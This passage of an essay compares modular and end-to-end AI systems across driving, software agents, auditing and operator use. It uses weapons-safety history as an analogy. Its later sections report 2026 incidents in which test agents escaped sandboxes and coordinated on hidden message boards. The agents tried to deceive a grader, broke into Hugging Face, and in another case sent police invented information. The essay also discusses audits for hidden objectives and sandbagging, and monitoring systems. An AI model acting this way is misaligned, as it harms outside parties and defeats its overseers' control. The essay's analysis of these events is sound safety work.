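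Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, sells end-to-end systems to carmakers. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that one network can adapt quickly to new cities and vehicles. Wayve showed a Nissan to journalists in Tokyo four months after first driving there. Kendall thinks it was reasonable five or ten years ago to object that nobody could interpret such networks, but that it no longer is, because the tools have improved. He also thinks it naive to expect engineers to be able to trace an outcome in any complex intelligent machine to one line of code. He says combining a learned system with a rule-based one often gets "the worst of both worlds". He accepts, however, that more data alone will not remove dangerous errors, and that the architecture must allow Wayve to make a safety case. Understanding AI pointed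 out a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram, so Wayve may be using more structure than its sales pitch suggests.

Mobileye keeps the most structure of the four. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, along with written safety rules that the system does not have to learn. In *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry?* (2026), the company grants that end-to-end systems can drive in a very adaptable, human-like way, but says their decisions can be hard to interpret, validate or change. Mobileye is still adding learned parts. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describes a new layer that interprets the wider situation more slowly while another part makes the fast, safety-critical decisions. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) presents the same general approach as a middle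 path between modular and purely end-to-end designs.

The companies now agree on more than they did a few years ago. All four use large learned models, and Waymo, Tesla and Mobileye all have their systems produce a readable description of the scene. They still disagree about whether the car should have to act on that description. None of them bases its position on a test that compared both kinds of system using the same data, sensors and onboard computer. Waymo's low crash rate shows that its hybrid can work, but Waymo also uses lidar and detailed maps, so nobody can tell whether dividing the system into parts caused the low rate.

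### Fixed steps or free choice

Developers of language-model products divide the work differently. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a design a "workflow" if its steps are fixed in code, like the hospital's sequence of calls for sorting patients, and an "agent" if the model chooses them.

Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest design that works and add complexity only when tests show it improves results. A single call to a model is often enough if the developer supplies relevant documents and a few examples. Workflows suit tasks that split cleanly into known steps, such as writing an outline, checking it, and then writing the document, while agents suit open-ended tasks that need an unpredictable number of steps. Anthropic also warns that ready-made agent frameworks can hide the prompts and responses that pass between parts, so a designer may build a system from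 separate parts and still struggle to find faults in it.

The value of readable interfaces is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a workflow has ten stages, each stage succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, and the result is right only if all ten succeed. The chance of that is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Now the developer adds a check after each stage. It catches half of the errors, and the system then repairs them successfully. Each stage still goes wrong 1% of the time, and the chance of a correct result rises to

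0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Checks that miss half of all errors reduce the failures from about 18 in 100 to fewer than 10. Without checks, the ten stages are worth building only if a single call that did the whole task would succeed less than 82% of the time. Checks raise that threshold to 90%.

The workflow's success rate depends on how much the stages' failures overlap. Without checks, it would succeed 98% of the time if all ten stages failed on the same difficult 2% of tasks, but only 80% of the time if no two stages ever failed on the same task. Checks can also introduce errors, because a check that rejects correct work can lead the system to "repair" something that was right.

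An agent may take many more than ten steps. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, fifty steps in a row would all succeed only about 36% of the time. In practice an agent can do better, because it can notice a failure and try another way. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide, lists this ability to recover among the strengths of agents. Recovery depends on reliable feedback, such as the result of running a program. An agent that summarises a legal document gets no such feedback when it leaves out a clause.

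### The case of Agentless

Programming was an early test of whether AI agents need to choose their own steps. In *Agentless* (2024), Xia, Deng and colleagues at the University of Illinois built a fixed procedure for repairing software faults. A language model narrows down the fault's location, from files to functions to individual lines, then writes several possible repairs. The procedure runs tests on them and picks one. The model never chooses the next step. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real faults from open-source projects, the procedure fixed 96, or 32%, at about 70 cents each. It fixed more than any open-source agent the researchers compared it with.

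By the end of 2024, the two approaches were about level. On SWE-bench Verified, a larger set of 500 problems, Agentless solved 50.8% with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic's own agent solved 49% with the same model. Agents then moved ahead as the models improved. A 2025 version of SWE-agent, one of the early programming agents, has a core of about 100 lines of Python and gives the model a command line and almost nothing else. It solved 65% of the same problems at its release, and more than 74% with later models.

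Developers had meanwhile trained models to work as agents, so these numbers don't compare the two designs with everything else held equal. But they show that a fixed procedure can make up for a weakness in the model and lose its advantage when the weakness disappears. The winning agent was also the simpler program, although its behaviour is much harder to predict than the three fixed phases.

Small pieces of structure can remain useful. When Anthropic built its agent for the same benchmark, the model kept making mistakes with relative file paths after moving to another folder. Anthropic changed the tool to accept only complete paths, and the mistakes stopped. The company spent more time on the tools than on the main instructions.

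### When several agents share the work

Some developers go further and give each of several agents a role, such as programmer, tester or manager. This resembles the modular approach, except that the agents usually pass each other ordinary prose, with no exact specification of what it must contain. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in records of such systems at work and sorts them into three groups: poor design or instructions, agents that misunderstand or ignore one another, and weak checking of the result. A readable interface is of little use if the checker looks for the wrong thing. When one system had to write a chess program, the agent responsible for checking confirmed that the code compiled but did not test whether the program followed the rules of chess.

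Cemri and colleagues also tried improving the agents' roles and how they worked together. This helped, but many failures remained. Their study catalogues failures in multi-agent systems and does not show how a single agent would have done on the same tasks.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs in 180 configurations, using models from three families and a fixed computing budget. On a financial analysis task, a multi-agent design with one coordinating agent scored about 81% higher than the single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every multi-agent design scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent.

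The difference makes sense given how each task divides. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs, and neither needs the other's findings until the end. In the Minecraft planning task, each action changes which materials are available for the next. Agents that split up such a task use much of their budget telling one another what has changed. Kim and colleagues also found that agents working separately and unchecked multiplied errors 17-fold compared with a single agent. Central coordination reduced this to about 4-fold. Adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task.

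Later guidance from the labs is broadly consistent with these results. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) recommends getting the most out of one agent before adding others. Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90% on its internal research tests. But such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic thought they suited most programming tasks less well because those offer less work that agents can do in parallel. Part of the advantage may come from using more computation. Kim and colleagues fixed the budget in their study to rule out this effect.

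### The Bitter Lesson

The rise of simple agents and of end-to-end driving fits a pattern that the computer scientist Richard Sutton described in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power, above all search and learning, eventually overtook those programs. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building their own ideas of how a problem works into a system, because those ideas hold it back in the long run. According to Understanding AI, Tesla and Wayve expect their designs to prevail for this reason.

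Bias and variance offer a way to see how this could happen. As a rough model, the error after n thousand hours of training data is

error ≈ b + v/n,

where b is the bias, which stays however much data there is, and v sets how much data is needed to reduce the rest. Suppose a modular system has b = 2% and v = 10%, and an end-to-end system has b = 0.5% and v = 100% (invented figures). After 10,000 hours, the modular system's error is 3% and the other's is 10.5%. They are equal at 60,000 hours, and after a million hours the end-to-end system is ahead, at 0.6% compared with about 2%. A team that tested both early on would pick the design that later loses.

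Waymo's history supports part of Sutton's argument, because the company replaced hand-designed descriptions with learned ones as its data grew. But the argument leaves open when learned methods overtake hand-designed ones. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) accept that more data and computing help, but argue that this route is too slow when a system must almost never fail in rare, dangerous situations. In Sutton's examples, researchers could let their systems lose many games or misrecognise many words while they waited for faster computers, whereas a carmaker has to meet a limit on risk before it can put its system on the road.

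A designer can also agree with Sutton about performance and still keep some structure for checking. Even if Waymo's cars drove just as well without the readable list of objects, engineers would still need the list to find out whether the car failed to detect the cyclist or detected her but predicted her path wrongly. A hospital might keep the form that its workflow fills in from the nurse's note, even if a single call to a newer model sorted patients equally well. Filling in the form takes extra time and computing, which is Kendall's complaint about hybrids, but the hospital can check the form against the note.

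This works only if the system uses the readable part to decide what to do. Engineers can test this by deleting the cyclist from the list in a simulation and leaving everything else unchanged. If the car still slows down for her, it is getting the information from somewhere other than the list, and a correct list is weak evidence that the car will behave correctly.

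## Do maintainers, auditors and operators do better with a system they can inspect?

Inspectability makes a system safer only if someone inspects the system. Maintainers can do so to repair or change it, and auditors to check its owner's claims about it. Operators, such as a triage nurse, can do so to decide whether to follow its advice in a particular case. The evidence on operators is partly negative. In one series of experiments, people who could see how a model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

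### Why a small change spreads

Software engineers use the term technical debt for the extra work that building something quickly creates later. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argues from experience at Google that learned models have all the maintenance problems of ordinary software, plus some of their own. Its best-known principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Because a learned model mixes all its inputs together, the principle applies to inputs, training settings and the choice of training data.

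A small example shows why. Suppose a model estimates how ill a patient is from two instruments that measure the same thing, each with its own random error. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical sizes of those errors, the most accurate weight for the first instrument is

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²),

and the second instrument gets the rest. Two equally accurate instruments get a weight of 0.5 each. If the hospital replaces the first with one whose typical error is half as large, retraining raises its weight to 0.8 and cuts the other's to 0.2, although nobody has touched the second instrument. With two inputs, a maintainer can follow this on paper. With hundreds of inputs and several layers, she has to retrain the model and see what happens.

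Correcting a faulty input can make a model's predictions worse. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that had learned to compensate for a long-standing error in one of its inputs. When someone silently corrects the input, the model goes on compensating. Fixing a blood pressure cuff that always read 10 mmHg too low would cause this problem in any model trained on its readings, including the hospital's point score. A maintainer who learns about the fix can raise the blood pressure threshold on the scoring sheet by 10, but a neural network has no single number to change.

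Many maintenance problems arise outside the model. Sculley and colleagues estimated that in a mature system, machine learning may account for at most 5% of the code, and "glue code" that moves data in and out for the other 95%. Other teams may also start using a model's output without telling its owners, and their systems then break when the owners improve the model. Replacing an opaque model with a readable one removes neither the glue code nor these hidden dependencies.

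### Simple first models and the Netflix Prize

*Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's engineering practice, advises teams to keep their first model simple. Most early faults are in the data and the surrounding software, and a simple model makes them easier to find. It also gives the team a baseline for judging more complex models.

Zinkevich adds that interpretable models are easier to debug, and logistic regression shows how. Training stops when, for every input j,

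Σ xᵢⱼ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0,

where the sum runs over the training cases, xᵢⱼ is the value of the input in case i, yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and pᵢ is the predicted probability. If the input is a yes-or-no question such as "arrived by ambulance?", the average prediction for the "yes" patients must equal the share of them who had the event. (This is exact only if training has fully converged and no penalty holds the weights down.) Suppose both figures were 12% in training, and a month later the model still predicts 12% but the hospital sees 20%. Either ambulance patients have changed or their data is arriving wrongly, and the maintainer knows where to start looking.

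A maintainer has to check a learned model, because it can get worse without anyone noticing. Google's app store, Play, once used a table that nobody had updated for six months. Refreshing it raised the app install rate by 2%.

In the guide, Zinkevich says a simple rule of thumb is a good way to launch a product, but he calls a complex one "unmaintainable" and recommends replacing it with a learned model, which is easier to update. The pipeline of a hundred written rules would probably count as too complex, even though anyone can read each rule.

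Netflix had to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy was worth. In 2006 it offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Amatriain's *Big & Personal* reports that after a year, the leading team had improved accuracy by 8.43% by combining 107 algorithms, which had taken more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix blended the two best algorithms and got a typical error of 0.88 stars, compared with about 0.95 for Cinematch, so 2 of the 107 algorithms provided roughly nine-tenths of the improvement. Before Netflix could use them, it still had to adapt them to handle more than 5 billion ratings, compared with 100 million in the contest.

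The entry that won the full prize two years later blended hundreds of models, and Netflix never deployed it. The company tested some of the entry's new methods and judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort. By then it was also moving from predicting ratings to choosing and ordering the films on each customer's screen. Readability did not affect the decision, since the two algorithms Netflix kept are not readable either. Netflix later adopted deep learning, which greatly improved its recommendations once engineers had added many new kinds of data.

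A large blend is also awkward to improve, because its accuracy depends on its members making different mistakes. If two models have typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

½ √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Sculley and colleagues warned that improving one part of a system can make the whole system worse. Suppose two models each have an error of 10, and their errors are uncorrelated. Averaging their outputs gives an error of about 7.1. If a maintainer reduces one model's error to 9, but the change gives the two models' errors a correlation of 0.8, the error of the average rises to 9.0.

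### When the supplier changes the model

Many companies now build products on a language model that belongs to someone else. They can't read its weights or control when those weights change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update weights, safety policies and servers while the address customers send requests to stays the same. It cites a measurement in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The later version often put formatting marks around its code that a human reader would ignore but that stopped a program from running it, so the code itself had not necessarily become worse.

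Providers also withdraw old versions, typically 12 to 18 months after release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). A company then has to check all its prompts, the written instructions it sends to the model, against a new version. Maintainers can read the prompts because they are in plain English, but nobody can tell from the text how the next model will respond. One customer's question may pass through five prompts, for a safety check, classification, rewriting, answering and formatting. If each has a 10% chance of needing repair (an invented figure), the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Separate stages make it easier to find the prompt that failed, but the company has more prompts to maintain.

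Few developers seem to plan for this. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five genuine migrations away from a retired model happened after it had stopped responding. Late migrations were more common when the provider gave little notice.

Preparation helps when moving to a new model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to make its first move and later only a couple of weeks. Tursio runs a fixed set of tests on the new model, rewrites the prompts that fail, and repeats this until everything passes. It then runs a second set of tests to check whether the rewrites broke anything else. This is the company's own account, and some of the time saved may have come from practice.

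An average score is a poor guide when replacing one model with another, because it can hide new failures. If the old model gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right and the new one gets 920, the new one may have fixed 60 cases and broken 40 that used to work, and customers will complain about those 40. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) calls these new failures item-level regressions.

A company can avoid surprises of this kind by running its own copy of a model whose weights are public. The copy is as opaque as any other, but it stays the same until the company changes it. For maintainers of these products, control over versions and a good set of tests matter more than any insight they could now get into the weights.

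### What auditors found with more access

Auditors have to find faults that the builder may not know about or may not want to report. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they can do this. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim: exploiting known errors in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. The three teams that had the weights and training data all found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model text and read its replies, did not.

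Only one team had restricted access, so the result could partly reflect that team's skill or luck. The three successful teams had access to both the model's weights and its training data. Some of them used labelled features extracted from the model's activity. But the training data included invented documents that described the errors of reward models, so a team could find clues by searching the text, without understanding the weights. In a real audit, the training data might be far larger and contain no such documents.

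In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published the results of another auditing game, which evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The auditors had the models' weights but could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others, so access to weights does not guarantee that an auditor will find hidden behavior.

Auditors and investigators can currently study a model's internal activity, its chain of thought, its actions, and the messages that agents send each other. *Loss of Oversight*, a report for which Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts, identifies more than twenty ways in which this evidence could become less useful. It rates how likely and how serious each one is, but these ratings are judgements, not measurements.

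For auditors who test a model before release, the most pressing problem is that models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) adds that more capable models will probably be better at concealing this. Taylor notes that auditors usually have much more trouble with faults a model cannot report on, such as an isolated backdoor, in which a particular trigger causes bad behaviour. Questioning such a model would not help, even if it answered honestly.

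Incident investigators depend heavily on the records a system leaves, as those who investigated the Hugging Face attack did. Current systems mostly store their memories as text. Taylor and colleagues warn that future ones may store them as lists of numbers, or may keep changing their weights between sessions. If the weights keep changing, the model that caused an incident might no longer exist a few days later unless the company had saved a copy.

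Some products already use simple classifiers of a model's internal activity, such as those that Goodfire trains. Taylor and colleagues consider the more advanced methods promising but not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical use. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagreed about how much oversight will be lost. They disputed, for example, whether designs that reason internally will replace those that reason in text, and whether a model's behaviour in scenarios built to tempt it into misbehaving is evidence of how it behaves in real use. Taylor personally thinks oversight is fairly decent now, though perhaps only because current systems are easy to oversee.

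An auditor may even have more evidence about an AI system's work than about a person's. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that AI systems leave extensive logs, reasoning and records of internal activity, and that a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. But *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) argues that an employee who approves a change can be questioned and held responsible, and that people often admit they are unsure. Current AI systems write equally fluent explanations whether or not they have good grounds, and a reviewer may accept a fluent explanation in place of evidence. If a coding agent claims that its patch closes a security hole, the auditor needs a test that fails before the patch and passes after it.

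### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Operators have much less time than auditors, and they see one case after another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether a readable model helps people in this position. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online used a model to help them estimate the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York.

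In one experiment, all participants saw the same apartments and the same price predictions, and the researchers varied only how they presented the model. Each participant saw a model that used either two facts about each apartment or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. The two-fact model added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom got no model. As the researchers expected, people who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box followed theirs. On average, participants would have done better by copying the model.

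The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms raised the model's price by $700,000. People who could see the weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people with a black box did. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model estimated its actual price most accurately, and those with a readable model did worse than those with a black box.

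A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, gave similar results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw a model, and the disadvantage of the readable model disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed weights had distracted people from the odd layout. To test this, they showed half of the 800 participants in the fourth experiment a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with the readable model again corrected it less. The message improved estimates overall, and among those who saw it there was no significant difference between the two kinds of model.

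The participants were not estate agents, and they were paid a flat fee of $1 to $2.50 regardless of accuracy. A nurse who has seen thousands of patients might notice an odd case whether or not the screen shows how the model works. The experiments also used only one kind of model and one task. Still, the experiments show that letting people see how a model works can do harm.

Later experiments suggest that an explanation can help if it saves people effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The paper argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain from it. Explanations reduced blind agreement when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot. The money at stake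 also affected how much people relied on the AI, so the flat payment in the apartment experiments may have made participants less careful. By this standard, a list of weights is a poor explanation, because it shows an operator how the model reached its price but she must still work out whether the price makes sense.

### Who should see the weights?

The researchers gained the most from the readable apartment model. They could see that it put a high value on every bathroom, so they could work out which apartments it would get wrong. They wrote that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. But seeing the weights made the participants worse at noticing a fault.

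It therefore makes sense to give each group a different view of the system, as Dykstra also recommends. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals from operators until they ask for them, having operators record their own judgement first, and warning them about unusual cases. The triage nurse would enter her own verdict and then see the score, with a warning if the patient's combination of measurements was unusual. The checker and the maintainers would have the full scoring sheet, the training data and a record of every change.

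Someone has to build and maintain the warning, and if it comes from another learned model, that model has its own maintenance problems. The warning would also miss some of the worst errors. Asthma is common, so a warning about unusual patients probably would not have triggered when the pneumonia model rated people with asthma as low risk. Doctors found that mistake by reading a model before any patient depended on it.

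## How dangerous is a capable system to those who build and test it?

The pneumonia model could not have harmed anyone until a hospital used it. Missiles and nuclear weapons can do harm long before they are used, and their designers have sometimes accepted lower performance to make them safer to handle. AI companies faced a similar problem in 2026, when models they were still testing broke into other organisations' computers.

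### Liquid and solid propellants

The Titan II was an American nuclear missile that burned two liquids, a hydrazine-based fuel and the oxidiser nitrogen tetroxide. Both stay liquid at ordinary temperatures, so the Air Force could leave the missile fuelled in its silo for years. The earlier Titan I used liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews had to load it just before launch. A Titan II could leave its silo in under a minute, according to The Mobility Forum's *AMC Heritage* (2020). But its propellants are toxic and ignite on contact with each other. In 1978 an oxidiser leak at a Titan II site in Kansas killed two airmen.

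A solid propellant is a rubbery block of fuel and oxidiser that workers cast inside the motor, so there are no tanks or valves to leak. The Air Force used it in the Minuteman missile from 1962. Its drawback is that it gives less thrust for its weight. Engineers express this as specific impulse, I, the number of seconds for which a given weight of propellant can produce a thrust equal to that weight. If a rocket has to gain a speed v, and g is the acceleration of gravity, then

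starting mass / final mass = exp( v / (g × I) ).

Suppose a rocket must gain 3,000 metres a second, and its specific impulse is 310 seconds with liquid fuel or 280 with solid fuel (round figures). The liquid-fuelled rocket has to start 2.68 times as heavy as it ends, and the solid-fuelled one 2.98 times. The solid-fuelled rocket therefore needs about 18% more propellant to bring the same final mass to the same speed.

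On the evening of 18 September 1980, two airmen arrived at a Titan II silo near Damascus, Arkansas, for a routine pressure check. According to the Defense Department's account, reproduced in the Broken Arrow Project's *September 19, 1980*, a repairman dropped a heavy wrench socket, which fell down the silo, bounced and struck the missile, causing a fuel tank to leak. About eight and a half hours later, the vapour exploded. One member of a specialist team died and 21 other people were injured. The nine-megaton warhead landed outside the silo without detonating. The Air Force later awarded medals for heroism to six of the men, including one it had earlier reprimanded, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*.

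A solid-fuel motor has no tank that a dropped socket could puncture, but crews cannot drain it before they work on it, and it will burn if anything sets it off. In West Germany in 1985, static electricity ignited the motor of a Pershing II missile as soldiers were taking it out of its container, and three soldiers died. The Air Force kept the Titan II until 1987 largely because it carried a far bigger warhead than any Minuteman.

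### Explosives that are hard to set off

Nuclear warheads contain ordinary explosive, which compresses the nuclear material. When American bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, the explosive in some of their bombs detonated and scattered plutonium but caused no nuclear explosion. Weapons designers later put insensitive high explosives, most based on the compound TATB, into many warheads.

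In 1990 a panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell compared conventional and insensitive explosives in nuclear warheads for the US House Armed Services Committee. An impact at roughly 100 miles an hour could detonate the conventional explosive, while the insensitive one needed more than 1,200. But the insensitive explosive gives only about two-thirds as much energy for its weight, so a warhead needs more of it. The Navy had kept the conventional explosive in its Trident II warheads to save weight. The panel was concerned about an accident while crews were loading the missiles, because the warheads sat close to a motor whose propellant could also detonate.

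### A simple engine with dangerous contents

The engine that lifted Apollo astronauts off the Moon had no backup, so Grumman, which built the lunar module, and Bell, which developed the engine, made it as simple as they could. It had one level of thrust and a fixed mount. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* explains that using pressurized helium to push the propellants into the combustion chamber did away with pumps, moving parts and controls. Reliability took priority over the engine's weight and performance, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Challenger*.

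A pressure-fed engine is less efficient because its tanks need thicker walls to hold a higher pressure than the combustion chamber. Designers also keep the chamber pressure low to limit that extra weight, so the engine needs a larger chamber and nozzle for the same thrust.

The engine burned the same two propellants as the Titan II. They ignite on contact, so the engine needed no igniter and had one fewer part that could fail when the crew had to return home. The same property made the engine dangerous to handle, and the technicians who filled the tanks had to wear sealed suits with their own air supply. The simple design still needed testing. Bell's engine had trouble with unstable combustion, and NASA brought in another company, Rocketdyne, to design the part that sprays the propellants into the chamber.

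### The July 2026 break-in

An AI agent with few parts can still be dangerous, because a capable model can do a great deal with only a command line, even during a test.

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used fewer safeguards than its products have because it wanted to find out what the models could do. The agents were not permitted to use the internet or contact one another, but they all installed software through one shared internal service, and they found flaws in it that let them do both.

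Some of the agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Others took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. A research model that it never meant to release did most of the damage.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. An agent left the first note for other agents during training on 12 May, and in late May one team noticed messages and forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the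 break-in.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's published description and expected a grader to check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

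METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, not steal the answers. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions online. Either way, the agents were trying to get a passing score, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

Many of the tasks were also impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents declined to take part in the attack, and one wrote that it was "clearly unethical".

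METR's account has limits. It focuses on the week from 7 to 13 July and leaves out the earlier incidents in training and the attack on OpenAI's own cluster. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though METR says the report notes every important removal. The three people working on it had too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

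### Similar cases at other companies

Anthropic reported on 30 July that its Claude models had got into real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside supplier had misconfigured a test environment, which gave the models internet access. The models were also running without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so they could not have sealed the environment better without changing the test.

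Anthropic then searched more widely and found incidents outside cybersecurity. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes a model that encountered an error in a university's scientific tool, found a weakness in the tool, and ran commands on the university's server. Another model sent the police a tip with invented information, which the system marked as spam. Anthropic said these cases did very little harm. They still suggest that a model doing an ordinary task can attack something to get past an obstacle. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) lists Google among the other companies affected.

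### How OpenAI changed its handling

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, regardless of plans for release. The July models caused damage without triggering this rule. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might have reached the Critical level until 7 August 2026, almost four weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

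OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also extended its monitoring. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If they find something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's reasoning and actions, and serious cases go to staff. Staff are expected to pause the run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false.

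OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about half an hour after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The test favoured the system, since OpenAI's staff already knew what the agents had done. An incident on 20 September gave better evidence. A model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

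Stopping the run took much longer. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, it should have halted automatically but did not, the staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI has since built a central control that can end any research job within 35 seconds of an instruction. If an alert came after 15 minutes and review took the full 30, a similar run would now continue for about 46 minutes, nearly all of it spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

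After the September incident, OpenAI paused its frontier training until 1 October. By then it had replaced the live internet in training with an offline collection of saved web pages. It had kept a few connections for services such as logging and authentication, and it set its own models to attack them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services". Saltzer and Schroeder would have expected this, because ordinary use would not have revealed the weaknesses. The models also found ways out of the virtual machines meant to confine them, and a way for separate agents to communicate through the hardware. OpenAI said the models found no easy way to reach the internet without being detected by its monitors.

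By November, a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least certain how a model will behave. Later, when the model has wider access, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software. It gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back because meeting its safety standards would take more time. Reuters had reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

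### What the precautions cost

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but put a figure on only part of it. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs, so with a fixed amount of computing power the company can do about 83% as much of that work. The September pause lasted 11 days. The offline web may also make models less useful. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepts that live access helps in teaching models to browse. OpenAI has not said how much skill they lose without live access.

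Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). From early April, the company had also moved staff, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy. Gizmodo quotes the company as saying this took priority, where necessary, over other work, including research.

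*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that the extra security from physically disconnecting the data centres would be worth it. He pointed out that this stricter isolation would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world.

### Is a model like a propellant?

Chemists measure how easily an explosive goes off by dropping a weight on samples of a few hundredths of a gram and recording the drop height at which half of them explode. The result roughly holds for every later batch with the same composition. Some hazards still come as a surprise, as static electricity did in the Pershing II accident, but the Army could then protect every motor of the same type in the same way.

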